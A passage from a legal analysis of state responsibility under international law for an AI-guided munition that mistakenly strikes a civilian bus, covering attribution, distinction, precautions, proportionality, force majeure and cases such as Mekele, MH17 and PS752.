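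Under Article 8, the claimant can instead show that the company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. If the commander told the technician to search that road for armoured vehicles, attribution is fairly secure, because the technician carried out the instruction and hitting the wrong vehicle was incidental to it. Haataja, in Liivoja and Väljataga, takes a comparable example from the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. A state authorises a company to attack another state's industrial control systems, and the malware spreads to a third country and causes damage there. The *Tallinn Manual* attributes that damage to the state, but would not if the company had used the malware for an attack of its own.

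Attribution becomes doubtful when the contract leaves the company free to decide where to fly and what to attack. The ICJ requires "effective control", a test it developed in *Nicaragua* in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had helped to select their targets. The Court held the United States responsible for this support but refused to attribute all of the contras' conduct to it. The state had to control the particular operation in which the violation took place, and the contras' general dependence on the United States was not enough.

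In 2007, the Court confirmed the test in *Bosnian Genocide*, a case about Serbia's responsibility for crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. It added that a state's instructions must relate to each operation in which violations occurred, not to the group's activities in general. Lawyers still disagree about how specific an instruction has to be. Haataja reports several factors that would point towards effective control of a contractor: a detailed contract, a decisive role for the state in planning and financing the operation, equipment supplied by the state, and specific goals. A company with broad discretion would be harder to connect to the state.

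The weapon's autonomy does not itself weaken effective control, because the test concerns the relationship between the state and the company. Haataja argues that the state need only control the company when the company programs and deploys the system. Jamming would therefore make no difference if the army had controlled the technician's operation until the launch. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, however, Zigane argues that opaque software and weakened chains of decision make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation. Opaque software makes it hard to explain why the munition selected the bus. But a claimant under Article 8 needs evidence of what the state told the people who launched the munition, which would be in orders and contracts.

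Retraining raises a different problem. Suppose the army launched the munition itself, but a month earlier a company had updated the classifier with new images, which caused it to confuse netted buses with armoured vehicles. The attack is still an act of the state under Article 4, but the company's update may not be. Article 5 probably does not apply, because updating software hardly looks like an exercise of governmental authority. Article 8 might apply if the ministry had specified the images or directed the training, but a general contract to keep the software up to date would probably not be enough.

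The difference matters only if the claimant argues that the careless retraining was itself the wrongful act. Even then, the ministry's decision to install the update, and any failure to test it first, are the state's own conduct. How much the ministry had to check is a question of due diligence.

### Weapons given to an armed group

The effective control test causes more difficulty when a state gives such munitions to a militia abroad and the militia launches one at the bus. Under *Nicaragua*, supplying weapons and training would not make the strike an act of the state, even if the militia could not have fought without them. The state would be responsible only if it controlled that operation, or if the militia depended on the state so completely that it counted as a state organ in fact. Under Article 11, the strike would also count as an act of the state if the state later acknowledged and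 adopted it as its own, but approval or praise would not be enough.

Zigane prefers the looser test that the Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used in *Tadić* in 1999. That test requires only that a state have "overall control" of a group, which includes helping to plan and supervise its military operations. This would make attribution easier for AI weapons. But *Tadić* was a criminal trial, and as the International Law Commission observed, the tribunal was deciding which rules of IHL applied, not whether a state was responsible. Since the ICJ has kept to effective control, a claimant who can prove only general planning and support has a weak case for attributing the strike. The claimant could still argue that the supplying state breached its own obligations by handing over the munitions.

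### An ally that supplied the weapon or the model

If state A builds a munition and state B launches it, the strike is B's act. A may still be responsible for its own contribution under Article 16, which covers a state that aids or assists another state in committing a wrongful act. This applies only if A gave the aid "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and the act would also have been wrongful if A had committed it.

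When a failure is unforeseeable, the knowledge requirement in Article 16 comes close to ruling out responsibility for assistance. A knew that its classifier wrongly matched 0.2% of civilian vehicles in tests, so it could foresee this kind of failure, but it did not know about the problem with buses under netting. Knowing that a weapon will sometimes err probably does not count as knowing the circumstances of a particular unlawful strike. If it did, almost any arms exporter would be at risk. Article 16 also requires a wrongful act by B. If the strike on the bus did not breach B's obligations, A did not assist a wrongful act.

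An assisting state's knowledge can grow over time. Suppose B's munitions hit three netted buses in a month, B told A's engineers, and A kept delivering the same version. Boutin thinks recurrent targeting mistakes can give an assisting state the necessary knowledge. Zigane thinks reports by the United Nations and others gave the American authorities knowledge of Israeli violations of IHL, including violations involving AI. But knowledge may not be enough. Where arms or other aid contribute to human rights abuses, the International Law Commission would ask whether the supplier knew of the wrongful conduct *and* intended to facilitate it. State A might know about the mistakes and want them to stop. The text of Article 16 requires only knowledge, so the claimant has an argument, but it may not succeed.

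Other rules may be easier to apply to A. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions obliges states to ensure respect for IHL, and Boutin considers it enough under this article that the state *should* have known. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it knows the items would be used to commit war crimes, and otherwise requires it to assess the risk of serious violations. Boutin argues that the treaty extends to AI technology for use in weapons because it covers parts and components. If so, it could apply to an ally that supplied only the trained model.

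### Joint operations

When several states fight together, attribution depends first on which state's organs did what. If state B's commander launches the munition after reading a reconnaissance report from state A, the launch is B's act and the report is A's. A would be responsible for an honest mistake in the report only if A had breached an obligation of its own. To be responsible under Article 16, A would again need knowledge, for instance that B was attacking the locations in A's reports without checking them. Boutin gives a similar example, in which one state supplies possible targets for further verification and its partner attacks them without adequate human approval.

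Article 6 covers troops that one state lends to another. If A places a drone unit at B's disposal and the unit exercises B's governmental authority, its conduct counts as B's. A unit that fights beside B's army but still takes its orders from A remains an organ of A. The arrangements can be mixed. If A's crew maintains and launches the munitions while B's headquarters chooses the roads, it is uncertain whether A placed the crew at B's disposal. Because an army launched the munition at the bus, the strike is clearly an act of some state, but the victims may not know which one to approach. Under Article 19, an ally's responsibility for assistance does not reduce the launching state's own responsibility.

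### A weapon hijacked by the enemy

None of the rules of attribution deals specifically with a weapon that the enemy takes over. Suppose enemy soldiers broke into the control link after the launch and steered the munition into the bus. Those soldiers are organs of the enemy state, so under Article 4 the strike is that state's act. The launching state should not have to answer for the strike as its own attack, though it may have to answer for leaving the link poorly protected.

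A munition hijacked by the enemy is a harder case for Gaeta's argument than an ordinary malfunction. The army launched an attack, and she attributes unintended engagements in the course of an attack to the launching state "whatever their cause". Read literally, that would include the hijacked munition's strike. A better reading is that the enemy ended the first attack and began another with the same weapon. But to tell one attack from another, a lawyer has to look at who brought about the strike, so attribution still requires some link between conduct and event. The Commission's phrase "sufficiently connected" allows for such a link.

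A strike can remain the state's act despite enemy interference. In the bus example, enemy jamming cut the video link, but the munition continued the search it had been launched to perform, so the strike remains the army's act. The same is true if enemy camouflage causes the classifier to misidentify a target, since camouflage does not give the enemy control of the munition. Attribution is less certain if enemy hackers had secretly altered the training images two years earlier so that the classifier would match anything under netting. The army still chose when and where to launch, which points towards attribution. The sabotage would also be an act of the enemy state if the hackers were its organs or followed its instructions.

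It may be hard to prove which of these happened. In the 1987 *Yeager* case, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal required a claimant to identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". A serial number in the wreckage shows who owned the munition, but not who was controlling it when it struck. Malik and colleagues cite a similar caution in the *Tallinn Manual* that tracing a cyber operation to a government's computers is usually not enough to show that the government carried it out. They would look for several independent traces that point to the same state. For the bus, these might include radio recordings, the munition's flight path and launch records, though the army itself would hold the launch records.

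## Does an unintended strike on civilians break the law of war?

A claim against the army must show that it broke a rule as well as that it struck the bus. The obvious rule is Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I, under which civilians "shall not be the object of attack". The 31 people on the bus were civilians and the munition dived at them, but the commander was attacking armoured vehicles. The claim therefore depends on whether "object" means what the weapon struck or what the attacker was trying to strike.

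In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) found it startling that lawyers had paid so little attention to this question more than forty years after the Protocol entered into force. She suggests this is because investigators of mistaken strikes on civilians mostly ask whether the army took all feasible precautions, and if it did not, they tend to find that it broke both rules. Her example is the American military's investigation of its 2015 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Such cases do not settle whether an attacker who took all feasible precautions but still hit civilians broke the law.

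### Three readings of the ban

On the first reading, any attack that strikes civilians rather than a military objective breaches the ban, whatever the attacker believed. Lawrence Hill-Cawthorne, a British international lawyer, set out the argument for this reading in 2018. The Protocol lists certain "grave breaches", which states must treat as crimes, and one of them is *wilfully* making civilians the object of attack. If the basic ban covered only deliberate attacks, the drafters would have had no reason to add "wilfully".

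The second reading limits the ban to purposeful attacks. Rogier Bartels, writing about criminal trials, argued that certain attacks that kill civilians violate IHL only if the attacker intended the harm. In a 2017 case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the English High Court described distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians". Pacholska accepts that this remark was arguably unnecessary to the decision. She gives more weight to the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's 2005 *Partial Award* on the war's western and eastern fronts, because few other bodies have had the power to decide whether a state violated IHL. The Commission rejected a claim over Eritrean shelling after finding no evidence that Eritrea had intended to hit civilians. But it named deliberate targeting and indiscriminate attacks only as examples of unlawful conduct, so the award does not show that intention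 is always necessary.

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic defends a third reading. In a 2021 submission to the European Court of Human Rights, he and Sangeeta Shah argued that directing an attack "implies some level of intent", which an honest and reasonable mistake of fact could negate. Under his definition, as quoted by Pacholska, a mistake qualifies only if the attacker took all feasible precautions to verify the target and then honestly believed that it was military.

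Milanovic supports this by noting that states often compensate the victims of such strikes *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal responsibility. Pacholska calls this argument feeble. The United States made the same kind of payment after the Kunduz strike, which many people consider an obvious violation, so such payments are weak evidence of what a state thinks the law is.

Pacholska nevertheless reaches the same conclusion, mainly from official statements. New Zealand's military manual says that a commander's decision is not unlawful if a place "honestly believed to be a legitimate military target" turns out to be civilian. The American manual requires good-faith judgments based on the information available at the time, and Israel has called the commander's intent critical. She found no apparent contrary practice. She also cites the old maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible,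 and the "Rendulic rule" of 1948, under which an American tribunal at Nuremberg judged a German general by the situation as it honestly appeared to him. That was a criminal trial, and she notes that the rule may not extend to state responsibility. She calls her conclusion "defensible", which seems about right given the limited evidence.

Hill-Cawthorne's argument is stronger against the second reading than against the third. Under the third reading, an unreasonable mistake breaches the basic ban, and the word "wilfully" still has a purpose because it separates criminal attackers from careless ones. The duty to verify targets also favours the third reading, since it requires only feasible checks, which implies that some targets will turn out to be civilian even after those checks.

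In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights (2025) ruled on a closely related case, the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. It held Russia responsible for both its own forces and the armed separatists there. According to FlightGlobal, the judges agreed that someone had fired the missile intentionally, most likely believing that the airliner was a military aircraft. According to a statement quoted by Dhaka Stream, the launcher, operating alone, could not distinguish military from civilian aircraft, and Russia had taken no measures to identify targets accurately. The Court found a breach of precautions and, despite the mistaken belief, a breach of distinction, which counts against the second reading. The ruling does not decide between the first and the third, because a crew that made no attempt to identify the aircraft had not made a reasonable mistake.

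The three readings give different answers about state responsibility only when the attacker took every feasible precaution, as may have been the case with the bus. When a mistake is unreasonable, the attacker has usually broken the rule on precautions as well, so the state is responsible under all three.

### A mistake that no person made

All this assumes that a person considers a target and makes a mistake about it. Nobody considered the bus, because the commander never saw it and the classifier's score of 0.94 was not a belief.

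One response is to treat the strike as a technical error, like a shell that falls short because its charge was faulty. Pacholska notes that lawyers traditionally do not regard harm from a technical error as a breach of IHL, but she thinks applying that label to every malfunction of military AI would be troublesome. UN-appointed experts on the war in Yemen were concerned by how often the Saudi-led coalition's investigators blamed civilian deaths on technical error when the coalition did not appear to have changed its procedures. The label also fits the bus case poorly, because no part of the munition failed.

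Another response is to look for the mistake in the commander's belief about the weapon. A belief that the munition would attack only armoured vehicles was false and hardly reasonable, since the tests had shown an error rate of 0.2%. If the commander instead believed that it would wrongly match about two civilian vehicles in a thousand, that belief was reasonable, and one wrong strike does not disprove it. A commander who understood a small risk and took it has not necessarily made a mistake, just as a surgeon has not necessarily made one when a patient dies of a known complication. Mistake of fact is therefore the wrong category for a classifier's ordinary errors. The question is whether the law allowed the commander to take that risk.

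The netting makes the bus different. The commander assumed that the test results would hold on this road, but they did not hold for a hot rear-engined bus under netting. The commander also believed that there were armoured vehicles and no civilians there. These are ordinary beliefs about the facts of an attack, and together they let us apply Milanovic's reading without attributing any belief to the software. They also seem reasonable, given the tests, the reviewers' approval and the two reports about the road.

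It is less clear whose beliefs must be reasonable, since a commander may reasonably believe something that the state's own test reports disprove. Pacholska asks whether the commander complied with the duty to verify the target, and considers it irrelevant whether the wrong information came from software or human sentries. That is a fair way to judge a commander, but if it were the only test for the state, a ministry could benefit from its own failure to pass on a warning. A court could avoid this by also asking whether the people who chose and supplied the weapon took proper precautions.

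Pacholska tests her view on an invented military base whose automated guns can recognise human attackers. Villagers carrying machetes for protection flee towards the base at night and ignore its warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to confirm the threat, they mistakenly confirm it, and the commander authorises fire. If no other precaution was feasible, she finds no breach. In the other version, a fully autonomous gun fires without human confirmation. She finds that this breaches the rules on both precautions and distinction, because the army clearly had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

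The bus strike falls between these versions. As with the autonomous gun, no person confirmed the target. But Pacholska reserves the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, and the munition's software was frozen. The base also had sentries available, whereas nobody could see the bus after jamming cut the video link. If the gun's attack was unlawful because no person confirmed the target, the lawfulness of the bus strike depends on whether the army could feasibly have arranged confirmation before the launch.

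### Is an unpredictable weapon indiscriminate?

A claimant could avoid the argument about mistakes by objecting to the weapon itself. Article 51(4) defines indiscriminate attacks to include those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, if the attack is also of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians "without distinction".

The objection is that nobody can direct a weapon without knowing what it will attack. Pacholska quotes a version by Tim McFarland and Jai Galliott, who say that people cannot meet their obligations under the principle of distinction if they cannot foresee that an autonomous weapon will engage only legal targets. In September 2026, governments agreed on a text in Geneva about unanticipated effects, which addresses a related concern.

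Taken literally, the word "only" sets too strict a standard. Guided missiles sometimes miss, and soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong person, but these errors do not make all their attacks indiscriminate. The definition of an indiscriminate attack concerns the nature of the attack, so one bad result is not enough to meet it. A munition that finds most armoured vehicles and mistakes 0.2% of civilian vehicles for them does distinguish between the two, at least in conditions like those of its tests.

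Good average performance is still not enough, because the circumstances of the attack also matter. In its 2007 *Martić* judgment, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found that the rockets Croatian Serb forces fired at Zagreb in 1995 could not hit specific targets, because of their characteristics and because they were fired from near the limit of their range. The same rocket might have been accurate enough against a large military target much closer to the launcher. By analogy, the munition must be able to distinguish its targets on the road where the commander uses it.

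The share of matches that are wrong depends on the traffic on that road as well as on the 0.2% error rate. If the munition recognises 90% of armoured vehicles and searches a road with four armoured vehicles and ten civilian ones, it will make on average 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 correct matches and 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 wrong ones, so about one match in 180 is wrong. With 1,000 civilian vehicles, the average number of wrong matches rises to 2, and about 36% of all matches are wrong. If the armoured vehicles have already left, every match is wrong. An army therefore cannot defend an attack merely by citing its classifier's error rate. In the bus example, the age of the reconnaissance report may matter more than that rate.

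The tests also did not cover netted buses. If the munition identified half of them as targets, it could barely tell civilians from soldiers on a road used mainly by such buses, even if its overall error rate were low. *Martić* suggests that a court should look at its performance on that road.

The attacker's ignorance might not be a defence here. For attacks with such weapons, Article 51(4) defines "indiscriminate" by what the weapon can do, not by what its user knows, so a claimant could argue that the launch was indiscriminate even though nobody suspected the defect. But no court seems to have applied the article to a defect that the attacker had no reason to suspect, and a court might hesitate to hold states responsible for one under this rule after refusing to do so under the rule of distinction.

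The argument is also weak on the facts of the bus example. The munition made the wrong match only because the bus had both netting and a hot rear engine, and the commander had limited the search to four kilometres of road where reports placed armoured vehicles and no civilians. The case would be stronger if the army had launched the munition without any report, to attack whatever it recognised, or if it had already hit several netted buses.

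### Precautions and the bombing of Mekele

Article 57 sets out the rule on precautions. Attackers must verify the target, choose weapons and methods with care, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

The most useful precedent for an unexplained strike is an Eritrean air raid of 5 June 1998. Eritrea sent four aircraft, one after another, to attack the airport at Mekele in northern Ethiopia. The first strafed the airport and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. The third and fourth, an hour apart, dropped cluster bombs on the neighbourhood around the Ayder School, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said the bombs killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185.

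After the war, the two governments set up the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission to decide claims between them. Its *Partial Award* on the central front dealt with the raid. Eritrea admitted one of the two strikes on the neighbourhood and called it an accident. Ethiopia replied that two aircraft whose computers were set for different targets could hardly have hit the same wrong place by chance.

The Commission found that both strikes had happened, but it was not convinced that either was deliberate. Eritrea had compelling reasons to attack the airport, and it had nothing to gain from a precedent of bombing civilians when Ethiopia had the stronger air force. The crews were also very inexperienced. The Commission could not determine what had gone wrong. Somebody might have loaded the same wrong data into both computers, or the third pilot might have released the bombs too early and the fourth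 might have aimed at the smoke.

The Commission still held Eritrea liable, using Article 57 as the standard. It did not criticise the choice of target or weapon, or even the use of inexperienced crews, because Eritrea had few others and the law requires only feasible precautions. But two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which in the Commission's view showed "a lack of essential care". Eritrea had also done little to find out why. The deputy commander of its air force questioned only one of the two pilots, and nobody inspected the aircraft or their computers. Eritrea refused to identify the pilots to the Commission, which therefore drew adverse inferences from the missing evidence.

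Mekele supports the claim over the bus because it shows that a state can be responsible for a strike that nobody intended and nobody can explain. But the Commission held Eritrea liable because it inferred carelessness from a very high failure rate, two misses in three runs, and from Eritrea's conduct afterwards, not merely because bombs fell on civilians. One wrong strike by a munition that engineers had tested on 1,500 civilian vehicles and in forty flights is much weaker evidence of carelessness. If the army refused to investigate, its position would begin to resemble Eritrea's.

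The Commission's concern about recurrence also matters for later strikes. *Mistakes in War* (2024) notes that the American military disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz strike but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Oona Hathaway, who wrote the article with Azmat Khan, argues that such errors are more common than governments acknowledge. The summary of a lecture she gave at the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law describes some of them as the predictable and avoidable result of a system that learns too little from its mistakes. If an army struck one netted bus and kept using the same software without a warning, it could hardly call a second such strike a reasonable mistake.

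In the case of the first bus, the commander may have breached the duty to verify if it was feasible to update the two-hour-old reconnaissance report. A quick flight by an observation drone might have been feasible, or jamming and a shortage of drones might have ruled it out. The duty to cancel helps a claimant less, because it arises when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, and nobody could see the bus after the video link failed.

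A claimant has a stronger argument about the choice of means. If another available weapon would have let a person confirm the target, the army needs a reason for not using it. The commander might also have been able to set the munition to abandon its attack if it lost contact. Jamming is common near a front line, so a state can foresee losing the link even if it cannot foresee the effect of netting. A claimant who proved that this setting was available, and would not have defeated the purpose of the attack, would have a good case under Article 57 even if nobody had foreseen why the classifier would fail.

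### Expected harm

Proportionality is less promising for a claimant, because it depends on the harm that the commander should have expected, not on the 31 deaths.

Suppose the commander allowed for five civilian vehicles on the road despite the police closure, with four people in each. At an error rate of 0.2%, the expected number of deaths from a wrong match is 5 × 0.002 × 4 = 0.04. Few lawyers would call that excessive in relation to destroying an armoured vehicle. The figure is too low if the test results do not apply to that road, but the commander had no reason to think they did not.

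It is also uncertain whether the rule covers this kind of harm. Lawyers usually apply it to people near a military objective, such as passers-by next to a tank, and Pacholska distinguishes those cases from attacks in which the target struck is civilians. Still, a commander who counts the possible victims of shrapnel has little reason to ignore those of misidentification, since both risks are known before the launch.

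Assessing attacks one at a time can hide the scale of the risk. With the same figures, 1,000 launches would have an expected toll of 40 civilian deaths, even though each launch alone would easily satisfy the test. The proportionality rule does not clearly cover that total, because it applies to individual attacks and not to a policy of using a weapon.

### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, two Iranian missiles destroyed Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran, which had been on alert for an American attack, announced three days later that its forces had shot down the airliner by mistake. In the application that opened the ICJ's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), Iran repeated that its military had misidentified the aircraft through human error, and added that those responsible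 had fired without the authorisation that regulations required. Iran also said it maintained in good faith that it had not breached the relevant treaties.

Dawn's *Western allies drag Iran to ICJ over downed jet* reports that an Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces in April 2023. The victims' families rejected the trial as a sham, according to PS752 Justice's *Chronology of Justice*, a record kept for their campaign. A Canadian court had ruled in 2021 that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism, but Iran took no part in that case.

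Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are pursuing Iran in two proceedings. Neither is based on the targeting rules, probably because IHL treaties do not let an international court hear claims under them, while civil aviation treaties do.

The first began in July 2023 with the ICJ's *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023). It relies on the Montreal Convention of 1971, which obliges states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aviation. The convention covers only intentional offences, so Iran's account that it made a mistake could matter greatly. In January 2025 Iran objected that the Court had no jurisdiction and that the claim was inadmissible, which suspended the proceedings on the merits. The four states replied in May 2025.

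The second case is before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation. It concerns Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Iran objected that the four states had not genuinely negotiated and that Britain had not proved that any of its nationals were on board. On 17 March 2025 the Council rejected these objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Iran appealed to the ICJ a month later, and the Council's proceedings have paused. The four states filed their response to the appeal on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026), and the families' chronology lists no later step in the litigation. Neither body has yet ruled on whether a mistaken shoot-down is a breach.

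Article 3 *bis* does not mention intent or knowledge, but its word "against" is almost as ambiguous as "object of attack". The ICAO Council has applied the article on the merits once, to flight MH17. ICAO announced in May 2025 that the claims brought by Australia and the Netherlands were well founded, and Russia has since appealed to the ICJ, according to the American Society of International Law. If the missile crew mistook MH17 for a military aircraft, as the European Court thought likely, the Council's decision suggests that a mistake does not necessarily prevent a breach, though it does not show that a mistake made despite taking care would be a breach.

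The PS752 case may not settle that either. On Iran's own account, those who fired ignored a mandatory check, so their mistake would fail Milanovic's test. The ICJ could therefore find a breach without deciding what happens when everybody follows the rules. Earlier shoot-downs, such as that of Iran Air flight 655 in 1988, have the same limitation as precedents for the bus.

### Strikes that cross a border

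If the munition had drifted into a neighbouring country and hit a bus there, that country would have a simpler claim. States must respect each other's territory, and the weapon's entry appears to breach that duty even if no one intended it, unless an excuse such as force majeure applies.

States argued over intent when about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace on the night of 9 September 2025. Poland called the incursion deliberate. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to attack any target in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. These explanations bear on how serious the incident was, but nobody argued that a lost drone has a right to cross a border.

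Intention matters more if the injured state wants to treat the incident as an armed attack, which would allow it to use force in self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ considered whether Iran had aimed a missile at American ships, or laid a mine with the specific intention of harming one. A stray munition could therefore violate a country's territory without giving that country a right to use force against the state that launched it. The violation would still be enough to support a claim for reparation.

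### The right to life

Human rights law also protects the passengers, if the relevant treaty binds the state and applies where the strike took place. Even then, not every mistaken killing is a breach. In *McCann* (1995), British soldiers had shot three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that the three were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that force based on an honest belief, held for good reasons, may be justified even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

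The court still found against the United Kingdom, by ten votes to nine, because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. They had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had presented mistaken assessments to the soldiers as certain. The state was therefore responsible for the mistakes of those who had briefed the soldiers, even though the soldiers' own belief was reasonable.

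This reasoning applies well to a weapon trained by machine learning. A court could accept that the commander acted reasonably and then examine the training images, the tests, the manual and the missing intelligence about netting. It would also expect the state to investigate the deaths effectively, which is a separate duty that the state could breach even if the strike was lawful.

However, *McCann* concerned a peacetime security operation. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that IHL determines whether a killing in combat is an "arbitrary" deprivation of life under the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights. A claim under that treaty would therefore be difficult if the strike complied with IHL. The European Court's ruling on MH17 also relied on the IHL rules of distinction and precautions. In wartime, the right to life is more useful for examining how the state prepared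 an attack than for avoiding the dispute about mistakes.

### The rules applied to the bus

| Primary rule | What it requires | Result in the bus example |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attackers must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. | Breach if any strike on civilians is enough. No breach if an honest and reasonable mistake prevents one, which is the better-supported view, or if only purposeful attacks count. |
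| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | Attackers must aim at a specific military objective, with a weapon that can distinguish it from civilians in the circumstances. | Probably no breach. The claim would be stronger if the munition often matched netted buses and many of them used the road. |
| Precautions: verifying the target | Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. | Depends on whether the commander could have updated the two-hour-old report. |
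| Precautions: choice of weapon and method | They must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm. | Breach if a weapon with human confirmation, or a setting to abandon the attack when the link failed, was a feasible choice. |
| Precautions: cancelling the attack | They must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. | Probably no breach, because nobody could see the bus after the jamming. |
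| Proportionality | They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. | No breach on what the commander knew, because the expected harm was very small. |
| Right to life | The state must not kill arbitrarily, must plan its use of force with care, and must investigate deaths. | Depends mainly on compliance with IHL and on how the state prepared the attack. Failing to investigate could be a separate breach. |
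| Respect for another state's territory | A state must not send its weapons into another state without consent or another legal justification. | Does not arise unless the munition crosses into a third state. If it does, there is probably a breach even without intent. |
| Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention | States must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. | Does not apply to a bus. Whether a careful mistake breaches it remains undecided. |

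## Can a state plead that the failure was beyond its control?

Suppose a court takes the strict view that any strike on civilians breaches the rule of distinction, so the strike on the bus was a breach. The army could still plead force majeure, meaning that the failure was beyond its control. This plea is of little use under the rule on precautions, which requires only what is feasible. An army that took every feasible precaution has not broken that rule and needs no excuse.

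Under Article 23 of the ILC Articles, force majeure is an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. A state cannot plead force majeure if the situation is due to its own conduct or if it assumed the risk. *A Genealogy of Force Majeure in International Law* (Paddeu, 2011) traces the requirement of impossibility to nineteenth-century practice.

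Fatemah Albader, who teaches international law in Kuwait, concluded in 2023 that the excuse should never cover mistakes by autonomous weapons. She is probably right about the bus, but several of her reasons would also rule out pleas that the law accepts.

### An unforeseen event

The munition worked as its developers had built it to, so no irresistible force drove it into the bus. The army would have to plead an unforeseen event, and the obvious candidate is the bus drivers' new habit of hanging netting on their vehicles.

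Under the official commentary, an event is unforeseen only if it was "neither foreseen nor of an easily foreseeable kind". This excuse therefore depends on the broader description of a failure. The army could easily foresee that the classifier would sometimes mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, because engineers had measured how often this happened. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999), the committee that drafted the article also wanted "unforeseen event" interpreted objectively, so the commander's personal ignorance of netted buses would not be enough.

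The army could answer that almost everything is foreseeable in kind. In the International Law Commission's *1572e séance* (1979), Sir Francis Vallat, a British member, also doubted that anything was truly unforeseeable, because people do foresee earthquakes and extreme weather. An earthquake may still qualify as an irresistible force, but an unforeseen event has to be described reasonably specifically, or no event would qualify.

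Albader's evidence of foreseeability is too general. She cites a semi-autonomous South African weapon that malfunctioned in 2007 and killed and wounded several soldiers, and argues that such events put states on notice. By that reasoning, one plane crash would make every later crash foreseeable. The army's test results are much better evidence because they concern this classifier and this type of error.

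### Software that the state chose

A state's decision to launch an aircraft or deploy a weapon does not bring everything that follows under its control. The commentary accepts force majeure when bad weather forces a state aircraft into foreign airspace, even though the state chose to send the aircraft up. This counts against Albader's argument that, because the state chose to deploy the weapon, a malfunction can never be beyond its control.

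A better reason for treating the bus differently is that nothing overrode the munition, whereas a storm acts on an aircraft from outside and overrides what the crew would have done. The developers fixed the munition's response to netting when they trained the classifier. The army did not control the netting, but it did control the choice of a weapon that could mistake netting for military camouflage.

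An earlier draft required the event to be "external". The International Law Commission's record shows that the drafters thought "beyond the control of the State" meant the same thing, and that they worried readers would take "external" to mean outside the state's territory. The record therefore does not support an argument by a state that deleting the word extended the excuse to defects in its own equipment.

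Some weapon accidents could still qualify as force majeure. Albader cites a 1970s UN Secretariat study which accepted that bombs accidentally released from a military aircraft in distress might qualify, and adds that the distress must have been unavoidable. If the munition had fallen on a bus because lightning damaged its steering, the army's plea would be much more plausible. She considers hacking the best case for an irresistible force, since no system is completely secure, but rejects the plea there too because the state chose to deploy the weapon. If enemy soldiers steered the munition, the launching state may not need an excuse, because the strike was not its act.

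### Was it impossible to comply?

France pleaded force majeure in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990 to justify removing two officers from the Pacific island of Hao. It had agreed with New Zealand to keep them there after French agents sank a Greenpeace ship. The tribunal rejected the plea because force majeure requires "absolute and material impossibility" and does not apply when compliance has only become harder or more burdensome.

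An army can normally comply with a ban on attacking civilians by not attacking. Waiting for fresh reconnaissance might have let the armoured vehicles escape, but that would have made compliance burdensome, not impossible. The army's best argument is that compliance became impossible after the launch, when jamming cut the video link and nobody could call the munition off. Albader accepts that a malfunction beyond repair could meet the requirement of impossibility. But nobody could stop the munition because the army had launched one that would keep attacking without a link, which counts against its plea.

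States usually settled older disputes about such accidents by diplomacy, and negligence seems to have mattered most. During the First World War, German airmen bombed La Chaux-de-Fonds in neutral Switzerland, and a French airman bombed Porrentruy. The states responsible attributed the bombings to the airmen's negligence, and promised to punish them and make reparation. In 1906, a bullet from rifle practice on a French warship killed an American officer in the Chinese harbour of Chefoo. The United States said that proper precautions would have prevented the accident, and it obtained reparation.

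The commentary also cites accidental bombings of neutral territory after navigational errors as examples of a valid excuse, though it is not always clear whether the excuse was force majeure or distress. These examples give some support for excusing an army whose equipment failed without anyone's neglect, but they do not show that a classifier's wrong answer counts as such a failure.

### The state's own conduct

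The 1979 draft denied the excuse of force majeure to any state that had contributed to the situation. James Crawford, the lawyer who led the final drafting, thought this too broad. In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999), he explained that states often contribute to such situations as part of a chain of events, without acting unlawfully. The final text denies the excuse when the situation is "due" to the state's conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, and the commentary requires the state's role to be substantial. A state can still use the excuse if it contributed unwittingly and in good faith, and its conduct did not make the event any less unforeseen.

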